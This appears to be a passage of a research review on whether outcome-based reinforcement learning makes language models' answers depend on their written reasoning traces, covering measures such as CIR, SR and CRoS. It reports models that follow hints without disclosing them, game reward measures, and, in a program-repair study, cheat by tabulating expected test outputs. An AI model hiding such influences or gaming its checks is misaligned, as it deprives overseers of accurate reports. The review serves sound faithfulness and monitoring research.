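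However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning in the first few checkpoints but a significant one by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviors that training built from scratch. If some of them control revision, training may create part of the mechanism even when the base model already writes the words.

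*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that models can combine simple skills into reasoning paths that the base model lacked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests a compromise in which training sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behavior near the limit of its abilities. But this debate is mostly about which problems a model can solve, and a model could learn to solve new problems without changing how it revises.

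The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes revisions more frequent is mixed. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found no increase in changes of strategy over about 1,000 training steps with much smaller models. No one seems to have published counts of revisions during a training run larger than R1-Zero's. Larger runs give rare behaviors more chances to appear and earn a reward, so the lack of an increase in a short run is weak evidence about what happens in larger ones.

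## Does outcome-based training make the written reasoning more or less decisive?

A model can learn to revise more often without its answers depending more on what it writes. Most experiments on single sentences, including the work that found narrower attention in one reasoning model, used distilled models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning increases that dependence. The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training.

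### When a reward for the answer also rewards the trace

In principle, outcome-based training could strengthen or weaken a model's reliance on its trace, depending on whether the model needs the trace to get the answer. Suppose the written calculation is right in half of a model's rollouts. In these two made-up tasks, accuracy depends on the calculation in one and not in the other:

| Task | Accuracy, right calculation | Accuracy, wrong calculation | Average reward |
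|---|---|---|---|
| Answer needs the trace | 90% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Answer available directly | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

On the task that needs the trace, rollouts with a correct calculation receive 0.45 more reward than average, and those with an incorrect one receive 0.45 less. GRPO therefore makes correct calculations more likely. It also reinforces the last step, in which the model takes its answer from the trace, because it gives every token in a successful rollout the same credit.

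On the other task, both kinds of rollout receive an average reward of 0.90. A correct answer is rewarded whether the calculation before it is right or wrong, and it would also be rewarded after a trace of empty phrases. The reward therefore does not favor writing useful steps or using them.

Outcome-based training can also make the written reasoning less decisive. A rollout earns the full reward when the model answers correctly despite an error in its written calculation, so training favors overriding such errors. A model that practises on thousands of similar problems may also learn to answer them without relying on the trace, after which the trace no longer affects its reward.

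There is good evidence that models follow their written work more closely when a task is hard for them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a correct solution, cut the text after it and let the model continue. When they changed a number, Google's Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Inserted remarks, such as a confident false claim, led to wrong answers in only 18.6% of cases on the same kind of arithmetic, so the changed number, rather than general disruption, probably caused most of the 64.5%.

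### Two scores for a whole trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what outcome-based training does to a model's use of its trace. Their main measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), compares the model's forced answers with its answer after the complete trace:

CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS( pₖ ‖ p_T )

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer when it has to answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average M:

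JS(P ‖ Q) = ½ · D(P ‖ M) + ½ · D(Q ‖ M)

D is the KL divergence. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else. Unlike the KL divergence, JS stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, and with natural logarithms its maximum is about 0.69.

For a small example, we can use steps instead of tokens and compare two traces that both end with the answer at 95%:

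| Step | Trace A, probability | Trace A, JS | Trace B, probability | Trace B, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.293 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.257 | 0.94 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.162 | | 0.0003 |

In trace A, the model needed most of the text to become confident in its answer. In trace B, it could have given the same answer after the first step, so the rest made almost no difference.

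Because CIR averages over the length of the trace, text written after the answer lowers the score. If the probability is 0.05 after the first of four steps and 0.95 after each of the others, the score is 0.12. If the model then adds six checking steps that leave the probability unchanged, the score falls to 0.05, even though the answer still depends on the same early steps. Wei, Shi and colleagues found that outcome-based training can add such checking, so a lower CIR doesn't always mean that the answer relies less on the reasoning.

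A CIR score near zero is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write, which is how Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues interpret it, or that the model never settled on an answer, since an answer whose probability stays at 5% throughout also scores zero. Like other measures based on forced answers, CIR can miss the effect of a plan.

Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is about an outside reader, unlike the earlier measures of sufficiency. They delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to another language model, the verifier, once with the question and once without:

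SR = 1 if the verifier's two answers agree, and 0 otherwise

A reader who hasn't seen the question could work out 2,400 from a trace about the hall that contains "47 × 53 = 2,491" and mentions the 91 broken seats, but not from one that only proposes to multiply the rows by the seats and subtract the broken ones. The paper acknowledges that SR is lenient, because a trace can get full marks while leaving out some of the steps. The choice of verifier matters little, since scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97.

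### Forty tasks before and after training

The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises with automatic checkers. The tasks included rotating a matrix, counting letters and solving small sudokus. The model started with intermediate accuracy on most of them, so it had room to improve. The researchers used 20,000 training examples per task and limited traces to 1,024 tokens.

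CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, so training neither reduced reliance in general nor reliably increased it. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks with low scores at the start rarely improved. The rank correlation between scores before and after training was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

Among these 40 tasks, CIR and SR both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, which isn't a general threshold. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the argument about credit, because such problems are hard to solve without written steps.

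The other three models the researchers trained also scored low on many tasks, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worst. SR generally improved for Qwen2.5-7B, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. Llama-3.2-3B failed most plainly, on a number-placement puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its trace consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the template in the prompt.

### What happens if the model never writes a trace?

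If a trace has no influence on the answer, a model should learn just as well without one. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by training the same model on the same tasks with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write traces was 5.3 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

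This is the study's strongest evidence, because the model has learned to answer directly rather than being interrupted in the middle of a trace. It suggests that low scores identify tasks where the model gained nothing from writing out its reasoning.

It doesn't follow that written reasoning is useless for those tasks. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and first trained the model to imitate traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. Then they applied reinforcement learning as before. These are the approximate scores at the end:

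| Traces imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without imitation and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. Written steps could evidently help with these tasks, but the model had not learned useful ones from the outcome reward alone. A few dozen examples seem to have been enough for it to start using them, much as Gandhi and colleagues found with backtracking in Countdown.

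The researchers also added one of their measures to the reward:

reward = correctness + α · SR, or reward = correctness + β · CIR

With both weights at 1, rewarding either measure generally also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Where the model had almost no initial ability, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy.

A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace. To check for this, the researchers recalculated the score after removing paraphrases of the question, and it still rose. A model can also exploit the CIR reward by giving worse answers when its trace is cut short, without doing any more of its reasoning in the trace. That probably doesn't fully explain the rise in CIR, because the traces also contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations after training. A test using resampling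 instead of forced answers would settle this better.

All of these experiments used small models that had not been trained as reasoning models before. The models were also trained heavily on one kind of task, which makes shortcuts easier to learn. Training on a broad mixture of difficult problems may give a model fewer chances to reach answers without relying on its trace.

### Better traces that the model needs less

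Training can make traces more informative while making the model less dependent on them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, found this in Qwen2.5-VL models that rate the quality of photographs. Given an image, the models write a trace and then a score. The reward depends on how close the score is to the average human rating.

To test reliance, the researchers kept the image and replaced the trace. They used either a trace that the same model had written for a different image, or a trace for the same image from the other version of the model (trained instead of untrained, or the reverse). The table shows how well the scores then matched human ratings of the actual image, as rank correlations on a set of artificially distorted photographs:

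| Model | Own trace | Trace for another image | Other version's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 7B, trained | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.79 |
| 32B, trained | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

A trace for the wrong image made the untrained models' scores nearly worthless but barely affected the trained 7B model. Training had still made that model's traces much better, since giving them to the untrained model raised its correlation from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained model didn't depend on the better traces, and did almost as well with the untrained model's traces as with its own.

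The trained 32B model still relied considerably on its trace. When it received a trace for another image, its scores correlated at 0.67 with the other image's rating, up from 0.58 before training. Larger models therefore don't necessarily rely less on what they write.

Replacing the trace with meaningless filler or shuffling its words changed the correlations by at most 0.05, even for the untrained models. Their "reliance" on the trace therefore means that they followed a misleading one, even though they could rate an image without a usable one. Training mainly reduced the 7B model's tendency to follow a trace that contradicted the image.

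Rating image quality resembles the second of the two made-up tasks, because the model can see the evidence for its answer directly. Li and colleagues also showed that the reward does not depend on how the model reaches its answer. In one experiment, they repeated a neutral sentence eight times in the prompts for most of the high-quality training images and wrote it once for most of the others. After training, the model rated the same image 0.59 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the sentence appeared eight times.

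### Why a model might ignore a corrupted step

A model that answers correctly after a step is corrupted may still have relied on its trace. As in the earlier editing experiments, it may have corrected the error in writing or found the right number in another sentence.

A model trained to check its work would therefore follow corrupted steps less often, even if it relied more on its written reasoning. A model trained to answer directly would also follow them less often. To distinguish these cases, one could force an answer right after the corrupted step, before the model can correct it, or alter every copy of the number, as Kang, Musker and colleagues did.

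Jia and Mu tried to separate the cases by having a language model judge label each recovery as a silent bypass or an open correction. Of 15,336 continuations in which Gemma recovered, the judge labeled between 4% and 89% as silent, depending on which of four prompts it received. Two human annotators agreed well with each other, and they judged many of the recoveries labeled as corrections to be silent. But a silent recovery doesn't show whether the model used another part of the text or already knew the answer.

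The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu compared three models:

| Model | School mathematics | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They attribute the low rates in the bottom row to reinforcement learning, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a distilled model and had no reinforcement learning of its own. They also altered steps in the solution the model wrote after its trace, so if the intact trace was still in view, the model could have gone back to it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how outcome-based training affects a model's reliance on its trace.

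### Where the fall of 10 to 14 points comes from

Basu and Chakraborty write that standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy holds up. They take the figure from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who compared versions of two open models that had gone through different kinds of training:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
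| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The score drops by 13.7 and 10.5 points between the second row and the last, but only in models where reinforcement learning followed imitation. In the one model that had reinforcement learning without imitation, the score was almost the same as in the base model. The evidence, which comes from two models with 7 billion parameters, is therefore too narrow to support the general claim that reinforcement learning lowers faithfulness.

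The score also measures something other than reliance. Han, Lee and Do had OpenAI's o3 write a flawed argument for a wrong answer, placed it at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a question only if three conditions hold:

1. Without the planted argument, the model's reasoning and answer agree.
2. With it, each part of the response agrees with what came before, or explicitly identifies the flaw that justifies the change.
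3. The planted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

Most failures were of the second kind. Typically, the model abandoned the planted argument without saying what was wrong with it. This makes the reasoning harder to follow, but it doesn't show that the answer was independent of the trace.

Under the third condition, a model also counts as unfaithful if it openly names the flaw and returns to its original answer, because the planted argument has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. A model that became better at rejecting bad arguments, openly or silently, would therefore score lower, so some of the drop could come from better error correction. The variation between subjects fits this explanation. After imitation and reinforcement learning, MiMo-7B scored 7% on mathematics, where a false step is often easy to refute, and 86% on legal questions.

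*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found a related problem in models that handle images and text, without planting any arguments. It reports that training for accuracy can make traces less likely to be correct and agree with the answer. This finding also concerns agreement, which doesn't show that the trace helped produce the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty's own experiments suggest the opposite. In their deletion test, the models they class as trained by reinforcement learning had the highest necessity, and they conclude that this training makes the difference. But they misclassified most of these models, because the two R1 models they tested are distilled. They also class Grok-4's reasoning mode, which had low scores, as not trained by reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that its developer has not disclosed this and that they inferred it from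 the model's behavior, which makes the argument circular.

Deleting one sentence of its explanation changed the verdict of OpenAI's o4-mini on film reviews 88% of the time. But when o4-mini received the review and a single sentence of its explanation, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. This rate is far below chance, so the scoring program probably failed to parse most of the replies, as with Kimi-K2.5's direct answers. Parsing failures may also explain the 88%.

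### Distilled models lean on their traces most

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after they wrote a trace. The test used multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school logic and science, mostly of types where written reasoning helps little. Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. When the reinforcement-learning models changed their answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to end up with the right one.

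The 65% partly reflects how badly distilled models answer without a trace. A model that first guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time, however it reached the later answer, and the distilled models started out much less certain than the others. Still, a model that can't answer directly needs its trace, so the difference in reliance is probably real on these questions.

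The many sentence-level experiments on distilled models may therefore overstate how much models trained by reinforcement learning depend on their written reasoning, at least on questions that such models can answer directly. The difference could be much smaller on hard mathematics problems, which neither kind of model can usually answer directly.

The three groups differ in more than one respect, so the study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned general procedures from their teacher's traces. They also note that these models had no training with human feedback, so they were under less pressure to write what people like to read.

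### Reliance and disclosure

A model relies on its trace if changing the trace would change the answer. It discloses an influence if it writes in the trace that the influence affected the answer. Safety researchers who read traces want models to do both, but training can change one without the other.

Like Macar and colleagues, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to the prompt and selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. In these cases, they measured both whether the trace acknowledged using the hint and how the probability of the hinted answer changed from step to step.

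In two of the distilled models, traces that didn't mention the hint often still raised the probability of the hinted answer gradually. These models relied on the trace even though it left out the hint's influence, which matches the results of Macar and colleagues' transplant experiment. In the reasoning models, the hinted answer was usually probable from the start and stayed so, even when the trace explicitly attributed the answer to the hint, so the trace seems to have had little effect on the answer.

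In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tracked how often a model's trace disclosed the hints it had used as outcome-based training progressed. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off well short of full disclosure. The early rise makes sense if the model learns to do more of its reasoning in writing, where the hint is likely to come up. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the trace mentions the hint, so the reward doesn't push disclosure any further. The result doesn't show whether the model came to rely more or less on its traces over the same period, because a model could mention more hints while using its traces less.

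### What larger training runs might do

The comparisons of the same model before and after training stop at 32 billion parameters, and the most detailed one used a model with 3 billion. The largest training runs differ in ways that could make models rely either more or less on their written reasoning. A larger model can answer more questions without writing anything, so the reward could do less to strengthen its reliance on the trace. But developers also train such models on harder problems, including long programming tasks that no model could complete in one go. On those, only rollouts with useful intermediate work are likely to earn a reward.

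The same model could therefore come to rely more on its trace for hard problems and less for easy ones, and an average over both would hide the change. A good test would take checkpoints from several points in a large training run, sort the problems by whether the model could already solve them without a trace, and measure reliance by both resampling and forced answers. Only the developers of the leading proprietary models could run this test on them, because outsiders have neither the checkpoints nor the raw traces.

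## Can training make the answer depend on the trace?

If a reward for correct answers doesn't reliably make a model use its trace, developers can try to train for that use directly. The usual way is to add a second term to the reward:

reward = correctness + λ · dependence

Dependence is high if altering the trace would change the answer or make it less likely, and λ sets how much dependence counts relative to correctness. The combined rewards that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried have this form. Rollout editing and self-training on pruned traces instead aim to shorten traces, and they don't test whether the answer depends on what remains.

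### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that deleting text or inserting errors tests two things at once: whether the model uses its reasoning, and how it reacts to missing or false information. They therefore change only the order of the steps. They treat each line of a trace as a step, draw two random orders that differ clearly from the original, and calculate

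F = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(scrambled orders)

Here ℓ is the average log probability per token of the final answer, given the question and the trace. These probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model saved before training.

Because the scale of F varies between questions, the researchers rank the correct rollouts for each question by F and convert the rank into a number ρ between −1 (lowest) and 1 (highest). The reward is

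R = correct + 0.2 · format + 0.3 · ρ

where "correct" and "format" are 1 or 0, and wrong rollouts get no ρ term.

Suppose a group has eight rollouts in the right format, five of them correct. In one correct rollout, ℓ is −0.2 in the original order and −0.7 and −1.1 in the scrambled orders, which average −0.9, so F is −0.2 − (−0.9) = 0.7. If that is the second-highest F of the five, ρ is 0.5 and the reward is 1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.35. The other correct rollouts get 0.90, 1.05, 1.20 and 1.50, and the wrong ones get 0.20. GRPO gives the correct rollouts advantages from +0.15 for the lowest F to +1.32 for the highest. Without the dependence term, all five would get +0.77.

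If all eight rollouts are correct, only their ranks differ. The usual form of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which then cancels λ, so dependence alone determines the update, even on questions that the model could answer without a trace.

The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, one about relationships between people and one about filling in number grids. They then tested it on five other kinds. For comparison, they also tried rewards based on cutting the trace short (the CIR measure) and on inserting errors:

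| Reward | Accuracy, trained puzzles | Accuracy, new puzzles | Average trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 37.0% | 1,331 tokens |
| Correctness only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 tokens |
| With CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 tokens |
| With inserted errors | 34.5% | 43.0% | 754 tokens |
| With scrambling (CRoS) | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 tokens |

CRoS's five-point lead over correctness alone on new puzzles was measured on 100 questions of each kind. With 500 of each, CRoS scored 44.9% and correctness alone scored 43.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. Gemma-3-12B also did better with CRoS, averaging 53.6% with it and 50.6% without it across five levels of difficulty. When the researchers used F itself in the reward instead of ranking, the smaller model's average fell to 34.5%, below the 38.0% for correctness alone.

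Using a frozen copy limits what the reward can achieve. F measures how much the order matters to the original model when it reads the text, not whether the trained model uses the text when it answers. The evaluation covers accuracy, reasoning quality and disclosure of hints, but it doesn't test whether altering the trained model's own traces changes its answers. The evidence that CRoS increases dependence is therefore indirect.

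### Dropping one step

Basu and Chakraborty propose contrastive step reinforcement to make single steps necessary to the answer. During training, the method drops a random step, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if it doesn't. A second version also requires dropping a step to shift the answer distribution by a minimum amount, measured by KL divergence.

In their only test, which they call preliminary, they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 200 school mathematics problems. The average reward was −0.14 and −0.13 for the two versions, compared with −0.34 for ordinary GRPO. They conclude that training can directly optimize dependence on single steps. But the methods optimize different rewards, so the averages are comparable only if the researchers used the same reward to score all of them. They also describe the average reward as a measure of task performance, which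 would not show whether answers depend on single steps. They report neither accuracy nor trace length, and acknowledge that necessity after training still has to be measured.

One of Basu and Chakraborty's figures suggests that the training did not make the answer depend on the trace. Over 50 training steps, the KL divergence after dropping a reasoning step stayed at about 0.0000035 nats, so removing a step hardly changed the answer distribution. They infer that the method preserves reasoning ability because the divergence was always above their lower limit. But that limit was −0.05, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so no model could have fallen below it.

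### Closing the direct route

A model can normally read the question when it answers, so the question can influence the answer directly as well as through the trace. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) makes the model answer from a trace of limited length, without the question, which guarantees that the question can affect the answer only through the trace. Training raised accuracy on school mathematics from 19.6% to 57.1%, and across tasks the method came within three to four points, on average, of a version that could still read the question when answering. Corrupting the trace lowered the answer's probability more than it did in that version. However, the model could still copy part of the question into the trace and do some of the reasoning when it answers.

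Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, restrict the direct route only while GRPO updates the model. The rewards stay the same, and the model can read the question as usual when it writes rollouts and after training. They compare four methods:

- The update mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question while the algorithm computes the update.
- The gradient mask allows this attention but keeps the update from reinforcing it.
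- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the question during the update, which makes the question a less dependable source for the answer.

In one experiment, Gemma-3-1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the guess appear in the trace much more often. To find out whether it also worked through the trace, the researchers changed the guess either in the trace or in the question, and measured how far each change shifted the answer distribution:

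score = (shift from trace − shift from question) / (shift from trace + shift from question)

If the change in the trace causes a shift of 0.6 nats and the change in the question causes a shift of 0.2, the score is 0.5. The score became increasingly negative during training with ordinary GRPO, but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks. This result concerns only one kind of influence, but it is the most direct evidence from these studies that training can move an influence from the question into the trace, because the researchers altered the text and no method optimized the score.

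In another experiment, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see in the prompt. They learned to store the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program. With ordinary GRPO, the traces almost never showed this. With CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, they showed it much more often, but the models kept cheating. In one published example, the trace contains some general remarks about the program, followed by the whole table, which the answer repeats. An answer can therefore depend on a draft in the trace without depending on the reasoning before it.

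Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints. CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. When the researchers added wrong hints after training, both models followed them about equally often, but the one trained with CoT Gradient continued to mention them. The two masks required too much compute to use at this scale.

The three main approaches compare as follows:

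| | CRoS | Contrastive step reward | Information-flow methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training favors | Traces whose order matters to the answer | Answers that change when one step is missing | Learning through the trace rather than directly from the question |
| Model sizes | 4B, 12B | 1.5B | 1B to 12B |
| Accuracy | Similar or slightly higher | Not reported | Unchanged on mathematics without hints |
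| Trace length | 7% shorter than with correctness only | Not reported | Not reported |

### Scoring well without better reasoning

A reward computed by cutting off the trace after each step favors models that state the answer only at the end. Suppose the probability of the final answer is 5% after each of the first three steps and 95% after the fourth. The CIR score is then 0.37, more than twice the 0.16 of a trace that reaches 95% gradually. A model could therefore raise its score by moving its result to the last line.

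The models that Yu, Chen and colleagues trained with such rewards often left out the derivation. According to a language model judge, only 27% to 30% of their traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. In the table above, CIR lowered accuracy by two points on the trained puzzles and by 7.6 on the new ones. This larger drop on unfamiliar tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier finding of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues that a reward for CIR preserved accuracy.

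Inserting errors has a different side effect. It discourages revision, because a model gets more reward for following the error than for correcting it. Words like "wait" or "actually" appeared in 12% of traces with this reward and 18% with a reward for correctness only. In the number game Countdown, 31% of steps tried out a calculation, compared with 80% for correctness only and 74% for CRoS.

To check CRoS for similar problems, the researchers varied where in a trace they inserted a sentence that gave away the answer. They argue that a good measure should give about the same score wherever the sentence appears. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for cutting the trace short, from 0.36 to 0.54 for inserting errors, and from 0.07 to 0.12 for scrambling. They conclude that scrambling is the most stable, but the scores have different scales. The highest scrambling score was about 70% above the lowest,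 compared with 50% for inserting errors.

A scrambled trace may also still contain the answer, and then the order of its sentences could matter little even if the reasoning is good. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which also shuffles sentences, checks for this by recording whether the correct answer still appears word for word in the altered text. Reporting F separately for traces with and without the answer would show whether CRoS rewards connected reasoning or stating the result less plainly.

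Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that a bonus for decisions that depend on the trace may reward a model for relying on having a trace, whatever it contains. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a conversation or stay silent. A correct decision received 30% more reward if cutting the trace short would have changed it. The bonus did not increase this dependence. Replacing the removed text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than removing it, so disrupting the usual format caused much of the effect of cutting the trace.

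### What a fully necessary trace gives up

A trace in which every step is necessary has no independent check. If a solution has ten such steps and each is right 98% of the time, the whole solution is right about 82% of the time. When it is wrong, a second, independent solution of the same kind would disagree with it at least 82% of the time, which would give the model a reason to recheck. But if the two solutions agree, deleting a step from either may leave the answer unchanged, and the contrastive step reward would penalize both.

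A model whose answer depends on its trace is also easier to mislead with text it didn't write. Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly continue from tool outputs, retrieved documents and the traces of other agents, any of which can contain a wrong step.

CRoS seems to have had a drawback of this kind. When a model switched to a wrong hint, it acknowledged the hint in its trace 34.0% of the time after training with CRoS and 18.8% after training with correctness only. But the CRoS model also had a higher sycophancy rate, 21.8% compared with 13.9%. If this rate is the share of questions on which the model adopts the hint, the CRoS model followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 14% of questions, and the other model on about 11%. (These estimates are rough because both rates are averages over four kinds of hint.) Someone reading the traces would then miss more cases with the CRoS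 model, even though it disclosed a larger share of them.

The CRoS model was also less likely to decline questions that have no proper answer, declining 4.0% of the time on one such set, compared with 7.6% for the model trained only for correctness. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger dependence may inherently have this effect, because it makes a model more likely to give an answer it wrote down while reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty likewise found that models with higher dependence scores agreed more often with wrong answers, but with only 11 models the correlation could be chance (p = 0.09).

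### Measures that training didn't target

A model's score on a measure is weaker evidence once training has targeted that measure or a similar one. Jia and colleagues mainly use a gradient measure, the share of the answer's sensitivity that comes from the trace rather than the question. Their methods act on the same pathways, so we should expect some improvement on this measure.

To validate the gradient measure, the researchers used two models that differed in how often they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer, Qwen3-8B (89.4%) and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (54.3%). The gradient measure ranked Qwen3-8B higher, while a KL measure, which compares the model's answers with the trace visible and hidden, ranked it lower. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the KL measure. But how often a model acknowledges hints can differ from how much its answers depend on the trace, so agreement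 with acknowledgment rates is not good evidence that a measure captures that dependence.

Mendi and Bent tested their models with probes and the filler comparison, neither of which had been part of the reward, and found little change. They also trained with the same reward from three random seeds, and those runs differed more from one another than models trained with different rewards did. Without a similar comparison across seeds, a one- or two-point lead for CRoS is hard to interpret.

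None of these experiments trained a model with more than 12 billion parameters, and most used short puzzles, arithmetic or small programs. A more convincing test would be to train a larger model on problems that require long traces, then resample from points within its own traces. If the answer had come to depend on the trace, changing the content of a step should change the answer more often than before training, but rewording the step should not. A model that had only become fragile would also change its answers when a step was reworded.
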